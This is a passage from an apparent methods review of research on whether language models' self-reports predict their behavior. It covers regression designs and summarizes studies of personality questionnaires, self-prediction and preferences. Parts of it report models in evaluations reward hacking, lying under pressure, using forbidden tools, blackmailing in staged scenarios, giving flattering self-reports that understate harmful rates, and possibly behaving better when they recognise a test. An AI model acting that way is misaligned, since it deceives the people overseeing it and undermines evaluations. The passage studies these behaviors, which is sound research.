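3. Look for models like R, which stated every fact correctly. Their deviations are all zero, so they help to estimate β_B but not β_W.
4. Look for empty cells. E, F and G never use a misstated fact, so their odds ratio is infinite and ordinary software won't settle on a value for β_W. A mild prior, which makes extreme values less plausible at the outset, solves this.
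5. Fit the regression. With the lme4 package for the programming language R, the formula is `B ~ deviation + average + (1 + deviation | model) + (1 | fact)`.
6. Report both slopes with their intervals, along with how much β_W varies from model to model. For β_B, check the interval by resampling whole developers.

In the step 5 formula, `1 + deviation | model` lets each model have its own within slope. Without it, the regression assumes stating a fact matters equally for all models, and the interval around β_W will usually be too narrow.

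If the tester ran each matched task 20 times, B can be the number of successes out of 20. The tester can also add V̄_f, the share of models that state fact *f* correctly, as another predictor. Without this predictor, β_W may partly reflect how easy some facts are for every model to both state and use, because w_f only partly removes that effect.

None of the studies below ran this analysis on self-facts. The closest is Kocielnik and colleagues' study of stated intentions, which ran the linear version on tendencies.

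### Specific questions and personality questions

Their study follows up *The Personality Illusion* (2025), by an overlapping team. That paper gave models human personality questionnaires and then measured their behavior in separate conversations. The models' answers formed coherent profiles, but only about 24% of the associations between traits and tasks were significant. Of those, 52% ran in the direction that studies of people would predict, compared with 50% by chance. Asking a model to play an agreeable character raised its agreeableness score but hardly changed its sycophancy.

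That result has at least three explanations. Models may be bad at describing themselves, broad personality traits may be the wrong thing to ask about, or using separate conversations may hide a link that would appear in a single conversation. Even in people, personality traits rarely correlate with a specific behavior above 0.20.

Kocielnik and colleagues compared two kinds of question to separate these explanations. The first came from a standard personality questionnaire of 44 statements, which measures the *Big Five* traits of openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. The second was based on the *Theory of Planned Behavior*, which uses a person's intention to do something to predict whether they will do it. Each question is about a specific behavior, as in "I intend to follow independent judgement consistently", and together they cover the person's attitude,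 the social pressure they feel, their sense of control and their intention. In people, intentions correlate with behavior at about 0.47.

The 11 models included Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3.1. All are at least a generation behind the current flagships. Each one completed four tasks:

- *Risk-taking.* In each of 20 rounds of a card game, the model chooses how many of 32 cards to turn over. Each card adds to its winnings unless it is a loss card, which wipes them out.
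- *Sycophancy.* The model gives a yes or no answer to 52 moral dilemmas, then sees each one again with a user suggesting the opposite answer. The score is how often it switches.
- *Honesty.* The model answers 30 knowledge questions, rates its confidence, and rates it again after seeing its answer.
- *Implicit bias.* The model sorts words such as "gentle" and "hostile" between two social groups.

For each task, the researchers wrote two opposing strategies, called policies, and asked the specific questions about each. For sycophancy, the two policies were judging independently and deferring to the user when uncertain. The researchers scored behavior from 0 to 1 by how well it fit the policy in the questions.

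Each of the 11 models ran at three levels of randomness, with three random seeds and three short system prompts (the instructions a model receives before a conversation). These 27 settings, combined with two policies, give 54 conditions per model and 594 rows in total. In the main experiment, the questionnaire and the task were in the same conversation.

The table shows the Mundlak slopes for the main question type in each task and for the Big Five traits that the researchers expected to matter. They put all scores on a common scale. For the Big Five, a positive slope means that the link runs in the expected direction. For example, the researchers expected more neurotic models to take fewer risks.

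| Task | Question | Within slope (95% interval) | Between slope (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk-taking | Intention | 0.30 (0.05 to 0.54) | 0.24 (0.04 to 0.43) |
| Sycophancy | Intention | 0.53 (0.09 to 0.98) | 0.16 (−0.25 to 0.57) |
| Honesty | Attitude | 0.47 (0.06 to 0.89) | 0.14 (−0.40 to 0.67) |
| Implicit bias | Intention | −0.63 (−0.79 to −0.47) | −0.03 (−0.07 to 0.01) |
| Risk-taking | Neuroticism | −0.05 (−0.12 to 0.01) | 0.63 (0.21 to 1.05) |
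| Risk-taking | Openness | 0.00 (−0.06 to 0.05) | 0.34 (−0.23 to 0.92) |
| Sycophancy | Agreeableness | 0.05 (−0.01 to 0.12) | −0.27 (−0.92 to 0.38) |
| Sycophancy | Neuroticism | −0.01 (−0.05 to 0.03) | −0.02 (−0.88 to 0.85) |
| Honesty | Conscientiousness | 0.01 (−0.01 to 0.03) | 0.68 (−0.26 to 1.63) |
| Honesty | Openness | 0.02 (−0.01 to 0.04) | 0.54 (−0.28 to 1.36) |
| Implicit bias | Agreeableness | 0.00 (−0.10 to 0.10) | −0.73 (−1.60 to 0.14) |
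| Implicit bias | Openness | 0.01 (−0.07 to 0.09) | −0.96 (−1.72 to −0.20) |

Answers to the specific questions tracked behavior within models on three of the four tasks. The Big Five traits did not track it on any task, though some of their between-model slopes are large. Kocielnik and colleagues conclude that personality scores capture stable differences between models but can't predict how one model's behavior shifts from condition to condition.

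Individual models differ widely from these averages. On a combined measure over all tasks, the correlation between statement and behavior was +0.75 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and −0.53 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an older model from the same company. These differences are also why the two methods of analysis give different results for honesty. Averaging the 11 separate correlations gives +0.67, whereas the regression, which fits one slope to all models, gives 0.47.

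The near-zero within slopes for the Big Five are weaker evidence than they look. A model's trait scores typically moved by only 0.13 to 0.21 points on a five-point scale from one setting to another, and these movements were mostly noise. When the researchers repeated the questionnaire in a new conversation with the same setting, the two sets of scores correlated at 0.01 to 0.10. By the attenuation formula, a correlation with behavior could hardly exceed about 0.3, even if behavior were measured without noise. The researchers argue that noise isn't the problem because a model's answers to the statements for each trait are consistent with one another, but that is consistency within one conversation.

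Their runs that replaced the random settings with 30 *personas* (short character descriptions, such as a retired businessman or a youth pastor) are a better test. Openness scores were then fairly stable across conversations (0.61). Within a shared conversation, openness still correlated with behavior at only +0.21 for risk-taking, +0.09 for implicit bias and −0.08 for honesty. So their conclusion about personality questions probably holds, at least for openness.

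### What "within a model" means here

In the grid of self-facts, item-level comparisons are between different facts. Kocielnik and colleagues instead compared the same model in different settings, answering the same questions about two policies.

The equivalent test for the assistant without memory would be to ask it "Do you remember our earlier conversations?" 27 times, with different seeds and system prompts, and to request last week's lease advice after each answer. The analysis would show whether the assistant invents advice more often on the runs where it claims to remember. If the model correctly said no all 27 times, no correlation could be calculated, because its answers wouldn't vary. The model could still misstate its training cutoff and write outdated code every time, which an analysis across facts would detect.

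Most of the link between stated intention and behavior in this study comes from the difference between the two policies rather than from the settings. When Kocielnik and colleagues plotted the results for sycophancy, honesty and implicit bias, the points formed two separate clusters, one for each policy, so the correlation mostly shows that changing the policy changed both the answers and the behavior. To check this, they took the difference between the two policies for each model and setting, then tested whether settings with a larger shift in stated intention also had a larger shift in behavior. The correlation was −0.02 for sycophancy and +0.46 for risk-taking. The risk-taking points also rose smoothly within each policy, so risk-taking is the clearest case of a model's intentions and actions varying together.

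The two policies may also explain the odd result for implicit bias. The researchers interpret the negative slope as a sign that models claiming to avoid bias show more of it, as some people do when they try to suppress a stereotype. A simpler explanation may be that the models' stated intentions didn't affect how they sorted the words. Suppose a model strongly endorses "unbiased categorization" and weakly endorses "fast, intuitive categorization", then sorts the words in the same stereotyped way under both policies. Its behavior fits only the policy it endorsed weakly, so the correlation is strongly negative. This explanation is consistent with the researchers' own figures, which show that bias scores barely changed between policies.

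### When the question and the task are in separate conversations

Kocielnik and colleagues then repeated the experiment with the questionnaire and the task in separate conversations. They used the same model and settings, but the model could no longer see its earlier answers or which policy the questions had named.

| Task | Question | Shared conversation | Separate conversations | 95% interval for the drop |
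|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | Intention | +0.47 | −0.07 | 0.39 to 0.69 |
| Honesty | Attitude | +0.67 | +0.53 | 0.04 to 0.25 |
| Risk-taking | Intention | +0.22 | +0.12 | −0.06 to 0.26 |
| Implicit bias | Intention | −0.59 | −0.66 | – |

The researchers traced the collapse for sycophancy, mentioned in the first section, to the models' behavior rather than their answers. Stated intentions correlated at +0.59 between the two versions of the experiment, so models described themselves in much the same way. Their sycophantic behavior correlated at −0.02, and for three models at −0.89 or lower.

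Models switched to the user's answer 55% of the time with no questionnaire in the conversation, 43% of the time after questions about deferring, and almost never after questions about independent judgment. The questions evidently worked as instructions, although nobody had told the models to follow the policy. A safety team that asked about independence and then tested for it in the same conversation would have concluded that these models aren't sycophantic.

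Even the Big Five questionnaire, which doesn't mention moral dilemmas or cards, changed behavior. After it, models switched answers only 17% of the time and turned over an average of 13.2 cards per round, compared with 8.9 without a questionnaire.

The honesty result is less solid than its average correlation of +0.53 suggests. In separate conversations, three models (Claude Haiku 4.5, Qwen 235B and Llama 3.3 70B) had correlations of +0.86 or more, while seven others had 0.15 or less. Since the task no longer mentioned a policy, the correlation mainly reflects whether a model's usual behavior fits the policy it endorses more. That is close to a single comparison per model repeated over 27 settings, which can easily produce extreme correlations in either direction. Across all four tasks, only Claude Haiku 4.5 and Llama 3.3 70B kept a clearly positive link between statement and behavior.

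Personas made the models' self-descriptions more varied and more stable, but no model that had lost the link regained it, and the honesty correlation fell further, to +0.38. Similarly, in *The Personality Illusion*, personas changed what models said about themselves more than what they did.

A study of self-facts should put each verbal item and each matched task in its own conversation, so that the assistant can't see its earlier answer while it does the task. Separate conversations also keep the matched tasks from affecting one another, since a reply that mentions one limit could prompt the model to consider the next. The model version, system prompt and settings should be the same throughout.

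A shared conversation is still the right design for measuring the effect of a reminder. For example, a developer who wants to know whether a reminder about memory in the system prompt would stop the assistant from inventing advice can compare its responses to the task with and without the reminder. This comparison doesn't measure how well the assistant's statements predict its behavior.

### What the between slopes from 11 models are worth

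As calculated earlier, even an observed correlation of 0.5 across 11 models has an interval that includes zero. Kocielnik and colleagues acknowledge that their between-model test has low power and offer it only as supporting evidence. Adding models wouldn't help much with the specific questions, though, because their averages don't measure what a reader would expect.

For sycophancy, the regression averages a model's intention to judge independently with its intention to defer. Because these are opposites, the average is a poor measure of how independent the model intends to be, and a model that agrees with every statement gets the highest score. The average for behavior has a similar problem. If a model switches its answer 80% of the time, its behavior fits "defer" at about 0.8 and "independent judgment" at about 0.2, for an average of 0.5. A model that switches 10% of the time also averages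 0.5.

This is an inference from how the researchers describe their scoring, but the results from separate conversations fit it closely. In separate conversations, the policy in the questions can't affect the behavior, and every model's average should be the same. The published between slopes for risk-taking, sycophancy and implicit bias are all 0.00. For honesty, where the two policies aren't opposites, the slope is −0.07. So the 0.16 for intention and sycophancy isn't evidence that models which intend to be independent are only slightly more independent. Testing that would require the answers about one policy and the raw switching rate.

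The Big Five slopes don't have this problem, because each model gives one set of answers about its personality, which the researchers compared with its raw behavior. The strongest slope is 0.63, for neuroticism and risk-taking, with a published *p* of 0.003. Models that described themselves as more anxious tended to turn over fewer cards. There are several reasons to treat this result as a lead rather than an established finding.

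The *p*-value relies on a bell curve, which is a good approximation when there are many models. With 11, the appropriate curve has thicker tails and gives a *p* between 0.01 and 0.02. The researchers also tested eight pairs of trait and task. Two were significant, but one of those, openness and implicit bias, was in the opposite direction to the one expected. With eight tests, a common correction requires a *p* below about 0.006, and neither result would meet that threshold using the thicker-tailed curve.

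The value 0.63 is a slope, so it isn't comparable with the correlations in earlier sections. Its size depends on how much the models differ on each measure. The interval for openness and implicit bias extends to −1.72, and a correlation can't be lower than −1.

Other models could easily produce a different ranking, too. The 11 models come from eight developers, and Kocielnik and colleagues didn't report how this slope changes when one is left out. They nevertheless recommend self-reports as a useful tool for choosing between models. For the specific questions, they describe the between-model link as weak in their appendix, and for the Big Five the recommendation rests mainly on one trait in one task. A company choosing a cautious model for financial advice would learn more by testing its shortlisted models on the card game or on a task closer to its product.

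### Behavioral dispositions in 25 models

Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs*, started from a design much closer to the grid of self-facts. They matched each statement to tasks written for it, so the columns are statements, not random settings.

They collected 260 statements from psychological questionnaires about empathy, emotion regulation, assertiveness and impulsiveness. They kept the 155 that could apply to giving advice and reworded them to fit an assistant. For example, "When I am upset at someone, I try to put myself in his shoes" became a statement that the model *recommends* doing so. A model rated its agreement with each statement from 1 to 7.

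For every statement, the researchers had Gemini 3 write 16 requests for advice, each with one action that fits the statement and one that goes against it. After three people checked each request, 2,262 remained. In one, a user has five minutes to buy a cheap trip to Iceland and hasn't checked their savings or work schedule. The 25 models were told to commit to one action and answered each request 20 times in their own words. Another model recorded which action each reply recommended. Ten people also chose the action they preferred.

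All ten people would have waited before booking the trip, so a model's advice there may reflect its common sense more than its impulsiveness. To control for this, Taubenfeld and colleagues compared self-ratings with advice only on requests where fewer than 70% of people agreed.

One study averaged each model's self-ratings for a trait and compared the average with how often the model's advice expressed that trait. Models with higher self-ratings often didn't express the trait more in their advice. All 25 models rated themselves below the midpoint of the scale for impulsiveness, yet most recommended the impulsive action more than half the time.

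Random variation in sampling is an unlikely explanation. Even on requests that divided people evenly, more than 90% of a model's 20 replies usually recommended the same action, so repeating the experiment would give nearly the same behavior. Poor matching between requests and statements is also less likely than in Contreras's study, because people had confirmed that each request tests its statement.

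Self-ratings of impulsiveness are therefore a poor guide to advice, both across models and for individual models. Taubenfeld and colleagues conclude that self-reports predict behavior poorly even when the scenarios closely reflect the statements.

However, the finding about individual models is a gap in levels, like the 11.9 points in the altruism study, so it can't show whether self-ratings and advice are linked. A model could recommend impulsive actions too often overall and still recommend them most for the statements it endorses most. A direct test is to rank each model's statements by its ratings and compare that ranking with its advice on the matched requests, which gives up to 155 data points per model.

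The crossed-effects regression would estimate this link and the one between models together, with the 155 statements in place of the facts. The statement effects would be important because if nearly every model endorses "think before acting" and nearly every model advises it, endorsement and advice will match within each model, and a tester could have predicted one model's advice from what the others recommended.

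## Whether the association is specific to the model

Suppose every model tested states the same six of ten self-facts correctly and uses exactly those six. Phi is 1 within each model, the strongest item-level association possible. But swapping one model's answers for another's would give the same result, so the answers contain no information specific to the model that gave them. A list of the six easy facts would predict every model's behavior just as well.

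### Subtracting what the models share

Some facts, such as the lack of memory, are probably easy for most models both to state and to use, and others are hard for most models on both tests. These differences in difficulty can create an association between the two results within each model, much as differences in general capability can create one between the two scores across models.

The remedy is *double-centering*: subtract each model's average and each fact's average, then correlate what remains. For the verbal results, the formula is:

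V′_mf = V_mf − V̄_m − V̄_f + V̄

V̄_m and V̄_f are the model and fact averages from the previous section. V̄ is the overall average, which the formula adds back because subtracting the other two removes it twice. The tester applies the same formula to the behavioral results.

The invented models H, J and K each state five of ten facts and use five.

| Model | Facts 1–4 | Facts 5–7 | Fact 8 | Fact 9 | Fact 10 | Phi |
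|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H | V 1, B 1 | V 0, B 0 | V 1, B 0 | V 0, B 1 | V 0, B 0 | 0.6 |
| J | V 1, B 1 | V 0, B 0 | V 0, B 0 | V 1, B 0 | V 0, B 1 | 0.6 |
| K | V 1, B 1 | V 0, B 0 | V 0, B 1 | V 0, B 0 | V 1, B 0 | 0.6 |

The apparent link between stated and enacted self-knowledge (phi = 0.6) comes entirely from facts 1 to 7, on which the models are identical. Double-centering turns those results into zeros. The remaining results correlate at −0.5 because, on the facts where the models differ, no model uses the one it states. Unlike H's own answers, J's answers predict H's behavior perfectly.

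When all models share the same six facts, the subtraction leaves only zeros, so no correlation can be computed. This isn't evidence that the models lack self-knowledge, because if every model behaves the same way, a model that knew itself perfectly would give the same answers as one that recited what AI assistants are usually like.

Double-centering requires at least two models. With *n* models and *F* facts, the remainders have (*n* − 1) × (*F* − 1) degrees of freedom. Detecting a remaining correlation of 0.1 with 80% power takes about 780 degrees of freedom, or about 21 models tested on 40 facts each. Related models add less information than unrelated ones, as they do in a model-level comparison.

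Repeated samples matter even more here because the subtraction removes the variance shared with other models but leaves the sampling noise. Suppose a model's true rate of use varies between facts with a standard deviation of 0.2 around an average of 50%, and other models share 80% of that variance. With 20 runs of each matched task, the subtraction would lower the reliability of the behavioral results from about 0.79 to 0.43. With a single run, the reliability after the subtraction would be only about 0.04. If a share *s* of the real variance is specific to the model, the tester needs 1 ÷ *s* times as many runs to restore the original reliability, which in this example means 100 runs instead of 20.

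For self-facts, specificity matters most where the correct answer differs between models. Most plain chat deployments lack memory, so a model can correctly answer whether it has memory from general knowledge about chatbots. Training cutoffs differ between models, so a model that states another model's cutoff will be wrong.

### Nine evaluations and a baseline

Another way to check specificity is to compare the model's statements with predictions that don't use them. The *cross-model baseline* predicts a model's behavior from the measured behavior of other models. The *noise ceiling* is the highest correlation a perfect predictor could reach, which by the attenuation formula is the square root of the behavior's reliability.

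Blandfort and Pawar used both in their study of how well models predict their own behavior. Besides caving to pushback, their nine evaluations covered:

- accuracy on exam questions
- picking a wrong answer because the exam awards it more points (*reward hacking*)
- demographic bias in decisions such as loans and parole
- using a forbidden tool under pressure
- lying under pressure
- breaking an airline's policy as its customer-service agent
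- handing the airline's customers over to a human
- blackmail and other harmful acts in staged scenarios

Each evaluation has several conditions, such as exam subjects, and the models predicted a rate for each. The study counts twelve models, but three (Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro) appear twice, with and without reasoning, so there are nine distinct models. Of the 108 combinations of model and evaluation, the researchers dropped nine in which the behavior never occurred and six in which reliability was below 0.5.

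The researchers chose the wording of the questions using one set of conditions, wrote down their predictions, and then scored them once on a *frozen test split*, a set of conditions they had held back. Of the 13 predictions, nine held, one partly held and three failed.

The table gives the average correlation between predicted and measured rates, and the median of that correlation as a share of the noise ceiling.

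| Source of the prediction | Average correlation | Share of the ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| The model, given a description of the situation | 0.04 | 0.00 |
| The same, asked about AI agents in general | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| The model, given its own measured rates in other conditions | 0.19 | 0.23 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, given the same rates | 0.28 | 0.34 |
| The model, shown the exact test items | 0.24 | 0.27 |
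| The same, asked about AI agents in general | 0.28 | 0.36 |
| Other models' answers about themselves, shown the exact items | 0.35 | 0.47 |
| Cross-model baseline | 0.53 | 0.69 |

The correlation of 0.04 for direct self-report is low partly because the researchers scored constant predictions as zero. On the forbidden-tool evaluation, for example, every model said in every condition that it would not use the tool. Showing the models the exact items raised the correlation to 0.24, but it was about the same when the question was about "capable AI agents in general" (paired difference −0.03, interval −0.10 to 0.03).

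Other models' averaged answers correlated even more strongly with a model's behavior, at 0.35. This is weaker evidence against a model-specific association than it seems, because averaging cancels some of the noise in the other models' answers, while the model's own answers are not averaged. A fairer test compares one model's answers with every model's behavior. Those answers correlated at 0.27 with the behavior of the model that gave them and at 0.25 with the behavior of other models, so swapping in another model's behavior, as in the invented example, barely lowers the correlation.

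A model's own record didn't give it an advantage either. In a side experiment, six of the models read their own and each other's measured rates and predicted the rest. They predicted their own behavior at 0.24 and the other models' at 0.25.

The 0.53 baseline has a different kind of advantage because it uses measured behavior. Blandfort and Pawar treat it as a way to separate shared from model-specific behavior, not as a threshold that a model's answers must exceed.

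### Where model-specific knowledge could appear

To estimate how much a model's behavior differs from that of other models, Blandfort and Pawar used:

model-specific share = 1 − (r ÷ c)²

Here *r* is the correlation between the model's behavior and the cross-model baseline, and *c* is the noise ceiling. If *r* is 0.83 and *c* is 0.85, the model-specific share is about 0.05. It was about 0.04 for exam accuracy, because models mostly do badly on the same subjects, and 0.10 for reward hacking. It was about 0.62 for forbidden tools, 0.69 for handing customers over, 0.76 for demographic bias and 0.97 for breaking airline policy.

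| Evaluation | Cross-model baseline | Model's own answers, exact items | Answers about AI in general, exact items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exam accuracy | 0.83 | 0.43 | 0.40 |
| Reward hacking | 0.89 | 0.29 | 0.38 |
| Caving to pushback | 0.67 | 0.37 | 0.43 |
| Lying under pressure | 0.73 | 0.20 | 0.37 |
| Forbidden tools | 0.46 | 0.06 | 0.43 |
| Demographic bias | 0.31 | 0.26 | 0.26 |
| Handing customers over | 0.38 | 0.22 | 0.02 |
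| Breaking airline policy | −0.09 | 0.11 | −0.09 |
| Blackmail and similar acts | 0.30 | 0.18 | 0.27 |

The failure to find self-knowledge on exam accuracy is therefore uninformative. The airline evaluations leave much more room to find it, and there the models' answers about themselves did better than their answers about AI in general. But these evaluations have only seven conditions per model, the models saw only the start of a long exchange, and a chance mismatch with the baseline would inflate the model-specific share. Demographic bias is a better test because it has 33 conditions and a large model-specific share. On that test, the two kinds of answer did equally well.

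After controlling for the baseline, the partial correlation between the models' item-informed answers and their behavior was still 0.12 (interval 0.05 to 0.20), and it was positive in 52 of 87 cases. The association appeared mainly in demographic bias (0.15) and caving to pushback (0.21), though the researchers had not specified the pushback result in advance. The remaining correlation may reflect a little self-knowledge, or a general sense of which items are tricky that the other models' average doesn't capture.

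Another check approximates double-centering. For each condition, the researchers subtracted the model's answer about AI in general from its answer about itself. They then correlated this difference with the gap between the model's measured rate and the other models' average rate. Across four versions of the check, the correlation ranged from −0.03 to 0.05, and every interval included zero.

This check could miss self-knowledge that affects a model's predictions about both itself and another model. In a preliminary experiment on exam accuracy, models' predictions about another, named model fit their own behavior (0.28) better than the named model's behavior (0.21). When asked about another model, a model may still partly work out its own answer to the question.

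### The flattering bias

Asking a model about itself changes the level of its answers. On six evaluations where a high rate is harmful, models predicted rates 15 percentage points lower for themselves than for AI agents in general (interval 11 to 19). The difference was 9 points when the models were shown the exact items. On exam accuracy, where a high rate is good, they rated themselves higher.

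One reason is that models tend to answer "Would you do this?" with a policy ("I would not") and the question about AI in general with an estimate of frequency. In a test that changed only the subject of the question, 72% of the answers about the model itself were exactly 0%, compared with 49% of the answers about AI in general.

Blandfort and Pawar found that, on average, self-reports from a description fell 19 points short of the measured rates, and answers about AI in general fell 7 points short. But on reward hacking, the self-reports were only 2 points too low, while the general answers were 31 points too high. A tester therefore can't correct a self-report by adding a fixed amount. Blandfort and Pawar added this analysis after seeing the test results, so it doesn't confirm a prediction.

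They list several other limitations. Models may recognize a test and behave better in it, which could explain why the frontier models never misbehaved in some evaluations. The model-specific share depends on which other models are in the pool, and a single percentage may leave out conditions that a model would have mentioned. The controls also can't fully separate ignorance from deliberate misreporting. The intervals are probably too narrow, because the resampling treats combinations of model and evaluation as unrelated even though they involve only nine distinct models.

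### Grammar judgments and near-identical models

A model is always more similar to itself than to any other model, so its answers may fit its own behavior best even if it has no special access to that behavior. Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, designed a study to address this problem, using 21 open models with 1.5 to 405 billion parameters.

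One study gave each model pairs of sentences, one grammatical and one not, that differ in a small detail. It measured how much more probability each model assigned to one sentence than to the other, without asking the model anything. Separately, it asked each model which sentence was better, using eight wordings of the question. It kept the 294 of 1,048 pairs on which the models showed some disagreement, then correlated each model's answers with every model's probabilities, including its own.

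The set included versions of one model, OLMo, that had the same training but started from different random values. If a model's answers draw on its own probabilities, they should fit those probabilities better than they fit another version's, but they did not. Answers fit the probabilities of similar models somewhat better than those of dissimilar ones, though no correlation was above 0.25, even within one model. After the researchers controlled for similarity, answers fit the probabilities of unrelated models slightly better than the model's own.

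The comparison with near-twins is a weak test of whether the association is specific to the model, because near-twins have nearly the same probabilities. If a model's answers correlate at 0.25 with its own probabilities, and those correlate at 0.95 with its twin's, the answers would correlate at about 0.24 with the twin's even if they reflected only the model's own probabilities. Comparisons with less similar models are more informative.

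In a second experiment, the models chose between two possible next words in Wikipedia text, recent news, grammatical nonsense and random strings of words. The nonsense has no right answer that could make all the models agree. The result was the same as in the first experiment, but the models were nearly perfect on the real text and answered almost at random on the rest, so self-knowledge would have been hard to detect in either. Song and colleagues acknowledge that larger, closed models might behave differently.

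### Two models, one question

Moran and Whiting tested the confidence of 20 models, each of which gave one yes-or-no judgment on each question in benchmarks of facts, law, mathematics and scientific code. They define *individuated metacognition* as a model's ability to judge, without trying a particular item, whether it can handle that item, in a way specific to that model.

Their main measure, *pairwise calibration*, tests whether a model that says it can answer a question does better on it than a model that says it can't. Shared difficulty cancels out because both models face the same question, as it does when a tester double-centers two models' results. They summarized the comparisons for each pair of models with Kendall's τ, a rank correlation.

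The average τ was 0.037 on trivia and 0.025 on olympiad mathematics, above chance but very small. The association disappeared among models of similar accuracy. A model that is more accurate and more confident overall than others can produce a positive τ even if its confidence doesn't reflect which questions it is good at.

They then shuffled the questions separately for each model, keeping every confidence judgment with its result. This preserves how well each model's confidence tracks its own success but removes the difficulty that models share. On most benchmarks, the shuffled data gave a clearly higher τ than the real data. The models' confidence was therefore accurate mostly because they knew which questions are hard for everyone.

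A second benchmark of mathematics problems was the exception, with a τ of 0.072 that remained when equally accurate models were compared. This association came from pairs in which one model was trained to reason at length and the other wasn't. Reasoning models often solved the problem before answering whether they could. That doesn't count under the researchers' definition, but someone choosing a model for the problem might not care how the model arrived at its answer.

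The average judgment of all 20 models also predicted a model's success better than the model's own judgment did in six of seven cases, even though the model's own judgment was averaged over 20 samples. For GPT-4o on the mathematics benchmark, the probability of ranking a right answer above a wrong one was 0.74 with the group's judgments and 0.63 with its own.

The title, *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition*, is stronger than the evidence. A single yes or no is a coarse and noisy measure, and subtracting what models share leaves a larger proportion of noise. In the Delegate Game, decisions to answer or pass contained a signal that several measures of difficulty didn't explain. But those controls didn't include other models' results on the same questions, so some of that signal may also be shared across models.

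### Models trained to predict themselves

*Looking Inward* (Binder, Chua and colleagues, 2024) found the clearest advantage for a model predicting itself. The researchers asked models to predict a property of their own response to a hypothetical prompt, such as its second character, whether it would be an even number, or whether it would favor the wealth-seeking option. The models had to answer without working it out in writing. The researchers then checked each prediction against the model's actual response to the prompt in a separate conversation.

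Before fine-tuning, the models predicted their own behavior about as well as always guessing the most common answer would. The researchers then fine-tuned each model on 30,000 examples of its own behavior, and a second model on as many examples of the first model's behavior. Both could learn any general pattern in the examples, so if the first model predicted its behavior better than the second did, that would suggest it has access to something the examples don't contain.

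On new kinds of prompt, Llama 70B predicted its own behavior correctly 48.5% of the time, while GPT-4o predicted Llama's correctly 31.8% of the time. GPT-4o predicted its own behavior with 49.4% accuracy, and Llama predicted GPT-4o's with 36.6%. General capability can't explain the result, since each model's behavior was predicted better by that model than by the other. With more examples, GPT-4o's accuracy on Llama leveled off at 35.2%, so the gap remained.

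In another experiment, the researchers changed GPT-4o's behavior by training it on 1,000 of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's replies. The training included no questions about GPT-4o itself. GPT-4o's predictions about itself then matched its new behavior 35.4% of the time and its old behavior 21.7% of the time.

These controls deal with shared difficulty better than a plain item-level correlation does. Song and colleagues object that Binder and colleagues didn't control for how similar the two models were, so the second model may have been too different to imitate the first. A nearly identical model trained on the same examples would be a stricter comparison.

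Binder and colleagues suggest that a model may predict its own behavior by *self-simulation*, internally computing the response it would give and then reading off the property in question. If so, the knowledge is specific to the model but covers only one response at a time. This fits the cases where the method failed. Models couldn't predict properties of long responses, such as the main character's name in a story they would write. When the task was to predict whether Llama would cave to pushback, Llama's accuracy was 74.5% and GPT-4o's was 76.5%. On a separate test of models' knowledge of themselves and their situation, models improved consistently only on a task about predicting their own next words.

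Blandfort and Pawar repeated this training on four newer base models and found the same pattern. Llama 3.3 70B went from 45.8% to 73.6% at predicting single responses, but the correlation between its self-reported and actual rates rose only from 0.18 to 0.19. When they trained models on their own measured rates instead, the training also changed the models' behavior, so a model's self-reports could partly describe how it behaved before training.

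The most promising version of this method for a self-fact is to show the assistant the lease request and ask whether its reply would contain advice. The assistant might then detect its own mistake even if it can't state the rule about memory. But the reply is several sentences long, and self-prediction has tended to fail on replies of that length. None of these studies tested this version.

### Stated preferences

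Preferences are a plausible place to find model-specific knowledge, since models can reasonably differ in what they prefer. Blandfort and Pawar credit several studies, including *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?* (Slama, Souly and colleagues, 2026) from the UK AI Security Institute, with finding that stated preferences predict behavior in particular settings. They object that none of these studies has a baseline that predicts behavior without consulting the model, so a correct prediction could reflect preferences that most assistants share. The objection doesn't show that the predictions are wrong, and it is weaker for behaviors on which models differ a lot.

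Predicting a model's choices accurately doesn't show that the association is specific to that model. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) inferred how seven models rank religions, animals, countries and policies from their choices between pairs. The rankings predicted each model's remaining choices 94.4% of the time on average. This shows that each model chooses coherently, but if the seven rank the options alike, any one model's ranking would predict the choices of all seven. The rankings were also inferred from the same kind of choices they predicted, so this result doesn't measure the association between stated and enacted self-knowledge.

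Predictions can be less accurate when the setting changes. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) estimated preferences from models' answers and used them to predict the models' choices in the final round of several games, where no later moves complicate the choice. The predictions were most consistently inaccurate for the model's own winnings. The size of the errors for the partner's winnings and environmental outcomes varied by game and model.

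A tester with preference data from several models can check specificity without new measurements by predicting each model's behavior from another model's stated preferences. If these predictions are as accurate as those from the model's own stated preferences, then stated preferences predict behavior, but asking that particular model did not improve the prediction.
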